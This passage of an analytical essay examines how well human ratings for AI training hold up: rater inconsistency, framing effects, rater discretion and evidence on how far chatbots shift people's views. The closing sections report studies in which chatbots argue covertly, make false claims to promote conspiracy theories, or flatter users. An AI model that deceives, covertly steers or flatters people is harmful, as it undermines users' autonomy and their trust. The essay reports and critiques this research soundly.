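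Even so, on each of the 15 questions, the same patient won in both groups. Adding the coin flip changed the margins but not the winners, as long as only votes for patients are counted. But chance is also a way to allocate a kidney. On one question, the group that had to choose a patient favoured one by 54 to 6. In the other group, 22 people chose that patient, 5 chose the other, and 35 chose the coin flip. If the coin flip counts as an option, that question's majority winner is one which the forced-choice group could not vote for.

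## Whether raters give the same answer twice

Raters also change their answers when the question stays the same. A rater who scores a reply 80 on Monday and 50 on Thursday may have been careless, may have noticed different things about it each time, or may have learned something in between. The cause matters for a vote because careless errors average out if they are as likely to be too high as too low, but if raters have changed their minds, their earlier answers are out of date and no longer belong in the profile.

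### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two public datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). PRISM, which Chen and colleagues also used, contains chatbot replies scored from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

Neither dataset was designed to test whether people give the same answer twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar texts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

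By this test, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%). The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Many of these may be pairs of different answers to the same prompt, since up to four models answered each opening prompt. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,011 conversations, which, with about 30,000 opening scores, makes at least 42,000 such pairs. If they make up most of the 43,933, the 55% mostly shows that people like some answers better than others, which is what the scores were meant to record. The typical rater's 56% may well come from the same pool.

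The PluriHarms figure has a clearer problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues later judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In 106 cases, raters scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher. So about 44% of the supposed inconsistencies were correct by the researchers' own later standard.

### Sorting 44 repeats into four kinds

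Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases into four kinds, each with its own remedy.

| Kind | Cases | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
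| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the rating task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

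Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases about matters of opinion, values or creative tasks. They take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. However, they classified a case as a non-attitude largely because nobody could plausibly have a preference about its content, so much of the match between content and category comes from the definition. They also acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

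The 44 cases also don't show how common any of these kinds is, because the researchers selected them for having a gap of at least 15 points. Forty-four large gaps would be a minor problem if people had scored 1,000 replies twice, but a severe one if they had scored only 60 twice.

Some of the repeats may not have been separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model to each message, and for a simple message the two could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanked the chatbot, and its reply mentioned the investment tips it had just given. The user scored this reply 100 and 50. It seems more likely that two copies appeared side by side than that the same exchange happened twice. Kirk and colleagues also report a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the scoring slider sat until someone moved it. A user who gave one copy 100 and ignored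 the other would produce this gap. Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of exactly 50. Such scores are still bad training data, but they may reflect the slider's starting position more than whether people have preferences.

### Two wordings of one request

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers tested the effect of wording instead. They used seven pairs of requests and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. A rater's two scores for an equivalent pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The largest gap came from one person who scored two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems at 100 and 0.

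It is debatable whether the requests are equivalent, and only one researcher made the judgment. Li and colleagues created the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful, and keeping at most two from each set. Some of the similar pairs may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. One reactor prompt mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and the other mentions maximising power output, and a rater might reasonably find the first more like sabotage. Another "equivalent" pair consists of two different but equally harmless questions, about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and where its chief executive went to college.

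Nobody rated the same wording twice either, so we can't tell how much of each gap comes from the wording and how much would have appeared anyway.

For a vote, the averages matter more than the individual gaps. Scores on the reactor pair averaged 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and adding raters wouldn't remove that shift. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes almost completely cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

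### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

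A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. But the prompts within a theme differ, and some are much worse than others. A rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 may be making a sensible distinction, yet this raises their ratio.

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and raters' ratios and average scores had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters tend to be more lenient. Part of this link could come from the scale, which stops at 100. If two raters see the same differences between ten prompts but one is harsher by 30 points, the cap could compress the differences between the harsher rater's scores.

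| Rater | Five prompts in a theme | Five milder prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.38 |
| Harsh | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.29 |

The harsh rater looks more consistent only because the scale capped a score that should have been 110. Dividing by each rater's overall variance doesn't fix this, because the ceiling compresses scores most for the most harmful themes. The bottom of the scale would also make raters who score nearly everything close to zero look more consistent, so the overall effect depends on which end of the scale raters' scores cluster near.

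Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency changes verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. They don't compare these results with panels drawn from a random half of the raters, which would also change some close verdicts.

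Even an 11% change would matter if the removed raters were giving meaningless answers. But if they are just more lenient, or better at telling mild prompts from serious ones, the filter removes votes from one side of a real disagreement.

Some evidence also suggests that the ratings carry information about individuals. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's ratings to the language model GPT-4.1 and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. A person's own ratings would not help if they were pure noise. But some of the improvement may come only from learning how harsh or lenient the person is.

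### Six kidney decisions, up to ten times each

Studies that repeat questions on purpose give better evidence. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial choices, but at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient.

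In a larger version, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Each session had 60 choices between patients who differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they stood to gain, their drinking and their number of children. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time, so each person faced each of these choices six to ten times. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

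This measure makes people look steadier than they are. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would appear to depart from their usual answer only about 34% of the time, on average over six answers, because the patient picked more often would count as the usual choice.

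Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, then used those weights to score the patients and see which choices were hard for that person. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close and when people used more features, and slightly less stable when people took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise.

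The response times are evidence against carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people took longer over their unusual answers, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one choice. They asked people to confirm each decision, and people went back to change it less than 2% of the time. But the random utility model predicts the link with difficulty, because the same amount of noise changes more answers when the scores are close.

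Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, to see whether people changed how they decided. They split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their models were.

| Answers | Model | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | With a fairly simple rule that became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | With a more complex rule that also became simpler |
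| Unstable | Stable | 55 | By weighing many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | By weighing many features, with shifting weights |

A median split labels about half the participants unstable, no matter how stable people are overall. Models fitted to only 60 choices will also differ somewhat by chance. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by simulating someone who followed one fixed rule perfectly. Simple models fitted to different sessions of the simulated person agreed on 89% of possible choices. The figure was 83% for real people and 78% for models of two different people. Real people's choices therefore varied more than a perfect rule-follower's, but random slips in applying an unchanging rule could explain the difference.

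Instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. A model trained on everyone's choices together had a smaller gap of 5 points, but made more errors in every group. Noise alone could explain these gaps, because no model can predict random variation in people's answers.

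For the most unstable group, the models made more errors the further they predicted beyond the session they were trained on, and the increase was clear for three of the four training sessions. Noise explains this pattern less well, because if people were only making random errors at a constant rate, a model should do equally badly on the next ten choices and on choices a week later. This is the best sign in the study that some people's way of deciding changed.

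An AI system shouldn't necessarily adopt the change. People whose rules became simpler may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those due to fatigue. The participants' last session should therefore count most if they were learning, and their first if they were tiring. Either explanation fits the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues also call for data on people's reasons.

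### What repetition cannot show

A consistent answer can still be an artefact of how it was collected. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass any test of repetition, but they would be voting on different questions. Repeating a question in the same words also repeats any bias those words introduce. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, who kept choosing one bet and pricing the other higher, would have seemed stable if asked only to choose or only to price. People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

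A rater's second answer can differ from the first because it is better. Someone who finds out that a chatbot's advice was out of date is right to rate it lower the second time. A filter that keeps only consistent raters would exclude people who changed their answers because they had learned something.

### A design that could separate the explanations

To tell noise, construction and learning apart, a study would have to vary the repetition, the wording and the information separately. Suppose a rater picks answer A with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. If the rater's answers are otherwise independent, two answers under different wordings will disagree more often than two answers under the same wording, on average, by exactly

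$$(p + q - 2pq) - \big(p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big) = (p - q)^2$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, answers disagree 62% of the time when the wording changes and, on average, 37% of the time when it stays the same. The change in wording accounts for the 25-point difference, but researchers who only compared answers across the two wordings would attribute all 62 points to it.

In the study, researchers would therefore ask each question several times in each wording, with other questions in between. They would then give relevant information to a random half of the raters and unrelated material to the rest, and ask everyone again in both wordings some weeks later. The three explanations predict different results.

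| Explanation | Same wording again | Change of wording | Weeks after new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers switch back and forth | No extra switching | No lasting shift |
| Construction from the wording | Answers mostly hold | Answers follow the wording and switch back with it | Answers still follow the wording |
| Learning | Answers hold until the information arrives | No extra switching | Informed raters shift and stay there under both wordings |

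Developers could run part of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For important datasets, they also suggest having the same raters redo 20 to 30% of the items after a week or two and rate some items in two wordings. They don't propose giving raters new information, so their method could detect a lasting change but couldn't show whether learning had caused it.

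Some construction would still look like noise. A rater might think of accuracy one day and warmth the next when answering the same question, and only the rater's reasons could reveal the difference. This kind of construction can often be ignored in a simple majority vote if it favors neither answer. Lasting changes are harder to handle. The random comparison can show that the information changed people's answers, but someone still has to decide whether the information was accurate and balanced enough for the new answers to replace the old ones.

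## Whether preferences can be elicited neutrally

Asking each question in two wordings can show that the wording changes people's answers, but not which wording a developer should use. That depends on the fourth premise of the argument against voting models, that no procedure for eliciting preferences is privileged. If there is a neutral way to ask, developers can use it and count the answers. Otherwise, whoever writes the question has some power over the result, and the people affected can reasonably ask how the developer uses that power.

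### Three claims about framing

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The food has to go in some order. The director could choose the order that is best for the customers, choose one at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or try to give people what they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think the last option, which sounds the most respectful, often isn't available because what customers choose depends on the order.

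In one real case, 49% of new employees initially joined a retirement savings plan when they had to sign up, but 86% did when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The employer can't avoid influencing employees by going back to the sign-up form, because that form also affects whether they join.

It is easy to run three claims together here:

1. Every question has a frame.
2. Every frame affects the answer.
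3. No frame is better justified than another.

Preferences cannot be elicited with complete neutrality, because the options have to appear in some order and in some words. But the presentation does not fully determine what people choose. Sunstein and Thaler, who emphasize the effects of framing, say that no framing is likely to get people to save 99% of their income, and that few customers would accept asparagus ice cream just because it was the default. The order of two answers also seems to make little difference to human raters' choices.

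The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. Every flat map distorts the globe, but navigators and land surveyors still have good reasons to prefer different maps. Sunstein and Thaler need the third claim to be false, because they conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off.

But their standard for a good frame doesn't suit a vote. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer a blunt chatbot or a gentle one. If the developer picks the wording that leads users to the answer that is better for them, the developer has decided the result before asking.

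For some questions, it is hard to see what would make one frame better than another. Sunstein and Thaler describe surveys in which people chose between saving lives now and saving more lives in a century. The answers implied that one life today was worth 45 lives in 100 years. But most people said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. And most preferred a program that saves 100 lives this decade, 200 in the next and 300 in the one after to a program with the same numbers in reverse, which seems to favour later lives. One could discount the last result because people like to see things improve, but one could find similar reasons to discount the others. So the third claim is false in general but may still be true of some questions, including some that developers most want to put to a vote.

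### Familiar, symmetric and random formats

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that following the usual practice is no excuse once its effects are predictable. In their version of the cafeteria, the manager, Carolyn, knows how every possible layout will steer customers. She loses her job after a customer protests against her layout, and untrained staff happen to recreate it almost exactly. Her successor, James, knows what the layout does and keeps it. The customer has as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. Likewise, a developer who knows that side-by-side comparison favours accuracy over warmth is making a decision by keeping it, even if it is the usual way to ask.

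Plain wording has the same limitation. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used "Which path do you prefer?" as their control question to reduce influence. The question doesn't point people to either rule for comparing routes, but it leaves them to decide what "prefer" means.

A symmetric format puts each option first equally often and describes both in the same terms. A symmetric version of the disease problem, for example, could say how many people would live and how many would die under each program. This removes any advantage an option gets from its position or description, but it doesn't remove a bias towards a kind of option. If we swap the order of two chatbot answers, the rater still compares them side by side, which gives extra weight to whatever attribute the rater finds most important.

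Employers can also drop the default and require everyone to choose whether to save. Sunstein and Thaler call this coerced choosing, and report that more people enrol under it than when they have to sign up, but fewer than when enrolment is automatic. They treat it as another option with its own effect on enrolment. It also overrides the wishes of people who would prefer not to choose.

Researchers can also assign frames at random. In a study that Sunstein and Thaler describe, researchers asked people how much they would pay for safer roads. They showed each person a starting amount, then moved it up and down to find the least and the most that person would pay. Because they worried that the starting amount might affect the answers, they randomly started some people at £25 and others at £75. To reduce the annual risk of death by 4 in 100,000, the £25 group would pay at most £149, while the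 £75 group would pay at least £232. Random assignment revealed the effect of the starting amount and kept either amount from influencing everyone, but a pooled figure would still have depended on the researchers' choice of £25 and £75.

### Averaging over frames

In general, suppose a share $s_f$ of raters would choose answer A under frame $f$, and each rater has a probability $w_f$ of getting that frame. The expected share for A is

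$$\bar{s} = \sum_f w_f \, s_f, \qquad \sum_f w_f = 1$$

This is a weighted average, so random assignment and averaging face the same question about weights.

The order of two options is the easy case for neutral elicitation. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of AI models' preferences, asks each question in both orders and pools the answers. Equal weights are the obvious choice because the two orders are symmetric.

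Most frames don't come in such neat pairs. Suppose that A gets 60% of the vote when raters compare two answers side by side, 46% when they grade each answer out of five, and 42% when they grade each out of ten. (These numbers are invented, and a tie counts as half a vote for each answer.)

| What the developer averages | Share for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side and grades out of five, equally | 53% | A |
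| All three formats, equally | 49.3% | B |
| Half side by side, a quarter for each grading scale | 52% | A |
| The two grading scales, equally | 44% | B |

The second and third rows use the same answers from the same raters and differ only in whether the two grading scales count as two formats or as two versions of the same format. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they give different winners.

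Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measurement comes logically before aggregation, because one has to know whether answers are preferences before combining them. That seems right for answers from people with no opinion. But here the developer has to combine answers to get a measurement, so the two steps can't be separated.

The formula also implies that A wins under every possible set of weights exactly when A has more than half the vote in every format. In that case, the developer doesn't need a neutral frame, at least among the formats tested.

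### Full information and a vote on the question

Requiring a neutral frame to tell people everything relevant rules out frames that hide something important, but it still leaves a choice among the many ways of saying the same thing. Sunstein and Thaler argue that information has to be presented in some form. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of people are alive five years later than when they hear that 10% are dead. Some accurate warnings even backfire, because frightened people stop thinking about the risk.

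Respondents could instead choose the frame themselves, which is appealing because the answers are theirs, but someone would still have to decide how to ask them which frame they prefer. Suppose raters vote on whether to compare answers side by side or grade them. If they compare the two formats side by side, most might pick side-by-side comparison because it is quicker. If they grade the two formats separately, they might give grading the higher score because it lets them say more. Each format would then win the vote that used it, and a third vote to settle it would need a format too.

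Sunstein and Thaler see the same circularity in asking which default most people would choose, if their choice depends on the default. They point out that a majority will sometimes make the same choice whatever the starting point. Similarly, a vote on formats would end the regress if the same format won however the developer asked. The vote could also make the procedure more acceptable to raters, even if it weren't neutral.

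Sunstein and Thaler also suggest choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. For AI feedback, this might mean using the format whose answers raters are least inclined to change. But people may stick with an answer out of inertia. New Jersey gave drivers cheaper insurance with no right to sue by default, and about 20% switched. Pennsylvania gave drivers more expensive insurance with a full right to sue by default, and about 25% switched. The rule would narrowly favour New Jersey's default, but the results mostly show that drivers kept whichever default they were given.

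### What an open question leaves to raters

Even the plain question "Which is better?" gives the rater latitude in how to judge. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges, who also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a rater has to interpret the request, relate it to several principles and decide which takes priority. The dataset records only which answer the rater chose.

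To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid racism and sexism". They compared these judgments with human choices in two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF. In 15 to 20% of pairs, different principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or none favoured either. Where the principles agreed, human raters still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14 to 20% of the time in the PKU data.

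Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The raters weren't told to follow the 21 principles, and they may care about something that isn't on the list. GPT-4o also judged whether the principles agreed. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against that agreement less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 7 to 9% of the time. Some of the rate at which human raters went against the agreement is therefore just disagreement with GPT-4o.

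The PKU data records which answer raters judged better overall, which more helpful and which safer. For each judgment, Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in conflicts. The ranking for "better" ordered 26% of pairs of principles differently from the ranking for "more helpful", and 32% differently from the ranking for "safer". Invariance doesn't require these rankings to match, because the questions are different. But a developer who asks only which answer is better lets raters decide how much safety counts, and trains on a weighting that nobody has stated.

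Training may not preserve the weight that human raters give to each principle. Reward models that Buyl and colleagues fitted to the data ranked 14 to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the raters. Language models trained with those reward models differed on 44 to 71% of pairs when asked to judge the same answers. These models are now old, and a model may use different priorities when judging answers than when writing them, but the result is a reason to check the finished system as well as the question put to raters.

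### Setting the question and setting the agenda

Choosing a format resembles setting the agenda for a vote. Among the 23 raters in the first example, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A chair could hold a vote between two of the answers, then a second vote between the winner and the third answer. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, A wins overall, and if it is between C and A, B does. The answer held back for the second vote always wins, so the chair can decide the result without voting.

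A developer who knows what each format favours has power similar to the chair's. The chair can change the winner only when the majorities run in a circle, whereas the developer can change it by switching formats even when there are only two answers. Agenda-setting is also easier to detect, because anyone with the 23 rankings can work out what would have happened under another agenda. If the developer only asked raters to choose between answers, nobody can work out what grades they would have given.

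A serious objection to treating all framing as a use of power is that unavoidable influence isn't the same as intended influence. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes a 2010 essay in which Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that shaping choices must be permissible where it can't be avoided, but hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people's choices would have been just as flawed without it. On this view, a developer wrongs people by picking a format to make a particular option win, but not by picking one for convenience.

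Ivanković and Moles reply that someone who can reliably predict the effects of every available format, including the current one, has to choose among those effects. Pedersen (2022) goes further in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, arguing that because designers unavoidably contribute to what people choose, they may often consider which choices they want to contribute to.

This is more convincing for cafeterias than for votes. An election official has to list the candidates in some order, and may know that the candidate listed first gains votes. The official isn't entitled to put a favourite first, but also bears some blame for keeping an alphabetical list known to help one candidate when rotating the names would be easy. Hausman and Welch are right that it matters why someone chose a frame, and Ivanković and Moles are right that leaving a frame alone can also be a choice.

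Ivanković and Moles limit their argument to cases where effects can be reliably predicted, but developers often can't make such predictions. In a version of the delivery game that involved chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped to steer people towards one rule for comparing routes, but the only significant shift was towards a different one. A developer who has never tested a format can honestly deny intending its effects, but if that were enough to avoid responsibility, developers would have a reason not to test.

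### What designers owe

As a first step, developers should publish the exact question, the response scale, the order of the options, the instructions and any training the raters received. Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017) describes critics' worry that nudges are harder for citizens to control than taxes or mandates because they are less conspicuous. The same worry applies to a rating form that most chatbot users will never see. Buyl and colleagues similarly want datasets to record raters' reasons and model documentation to report how much discretion raters had.

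Developers should try several formats on important questions and report each result separately, as well as any average. Even if they publish the form, nobody can rerun the vote in a format they never used. But splitting 1,000 raters between two formats raises the margin of error for each from about 3 percentage points to about 4.4. The usual checks may also miss problems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters failed to notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, and that the resulting errors in the training data didn't show up in standard evaluation metrics.

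That finding also means that developers can't rely on raters to notice when something has gone wrong. People affected by the system need a way to contest the question itself, including by proposing a format that the developer didn't consider. This doesn't end the regress, since someone has to decide which challenges to accept, but the developer no longer controls the list of formats alone.

Developers should justify any intentional steering. Buyl and colleagues point out that OpenAI once selected raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Selecting raters this way might be a sensible check that they understand a task with right answers, but on a question of values it lets the researchers influence who votes. A useful test is whether the developer can defend the steering without mentioning which option it helps.

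Some deliberate shaping passes this test easily. Hausman and Welch exempt measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract bad decisions without pushing people towards any particular option. *Aligning to Illusions* suggests having raters state their criteria before they commit to an answer, which could work similarly. A developer could also show raters a fact-check of each answer, which would aim to correct mistakes whichever answer contains them.

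None of this determines a winner when the formats disagree. If raters prefer A in a side-by-side comparison but give B higher grades, the developer still has to decide how to train the system. The developer might choose A for a stated reason, or let each user choose between the two, but shouldn't tell the public that the raters chose A.

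## How far AI systems move people's views in practice

A developer influences the answers by wording the question, and may influence them again if the trained system changes the people who give the next round of feedback. How much real systems change people, and whether those changes reach the training data, are empirical questions.

The evidence depends heavily on what is supposed to change. A chatbot could change a belief (reactors cause fewer deaths than coal plants), a policy opinion (the country should build reactors), a taste (short, blunt answers are better than long, warm ones) or a basic value (future generations matter as much as the present one). Most of the experiments measure policy opinions, which can change without any change in values. For example, someone who has always cared about safety may come to favour reactors just by learning that they cause fewer deaths than coal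 plants.

### A fourteen-minute argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

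| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, against 24 to 34% after talking to a human. (Some would have crossed the midpoint anyway, since people's answers waver.)

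The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

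If false claims changed someone's mind, a correction might restore the original opinion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, found that corrections worked this way for beliefs. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. Chatbots told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies.

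Chatbots can change what people do as well. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no sign that larger effects on opinion came with larger effects on action, so a large shift on an opinion scale is a poor guide to what people will do.

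### What is left months later

Much of the shift in opinion after a conversation with an AI system fades within weeks, but some of it lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that an effect on attitudes to immigration shrank from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points after five weeks, which is 57% of the original.

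| Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| British policy opinions, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Attitudes to immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| British policy opinions, 2026 study | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| Donations to charity | 4.5 months (median) | Not detectable |

The 14% is the share of the shift that remained after it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on opinion.

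These figures suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it kept shrinking by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months ($0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$). The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but a small part of the change seems to last.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether that remainder adds up over repeated conversations, which matters for anyone who talks to a chatbot every day. If each conversation added another 1.9 points, ten on the same issue could move someone 19 points. If later conversations only renewed the same fading effect, ten might leave little more than one.

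### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on gradual influence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also did, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

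Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to conversations that a chatbot can't force its users to have.

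This is reassuring about one version of the worry, that a chatbot subtly pushes a political view and users gradually adopt it. A 1-point shift could change the result of a two-way vote only if the leading side were less than 2 points ahead.

The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one, but this doesn't show that covert arguments are weak. The same result could occur if every user encountered covert arguments that were a tenth as persuasive as the open ones, or if the arguments were equally persuasive but the subject came up for only one user in ten. The effect of some covert arguments may also have faded by the final survey. The overall effect is the right measure for a developer who wants to know what a slanted chatbot does in ordinary use, but it can't be applied to subjects that come up much more often.

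Users' tastes in chatbot replies are the obvious example of preferences that repeated exposure might change. An economic policy may come up once in eight weeks, or never, but every reply has a length and a tone. A chatbot that flatters its users may do so dozens of times a day. The experiment gives little indication of whether such frequent exposure would have a large or small effect on their tastes.

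There is less evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should see the effects by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence. Both arguments are stronger against dramatic campaigns than against slow change. If a popular chatbot moved all its users slightly in one direction, there would be no obvious unaffected group to compare them with.

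### Tastes, values and conviction

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had chatbots argue for higher or lower spending by appealing to values such as national strength or domestic priorities. Moderates seemed easier to move than people with firm ideological commitments. The study raises the concern that users may take the chatbot's arguments for their own clarified views. That would be a problem for counting reflective preferences, since people who had been steered would sincerely report that they had thought the issue through. But this concern is about how people might interpret their change of mind, and the chatbots appealed to values that many participants already held.

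A chatbot may also change how firmly people hold a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether chatbots could make people more or less sure of their political opinions. The conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the paper found no evidence that chatbots could raise it.

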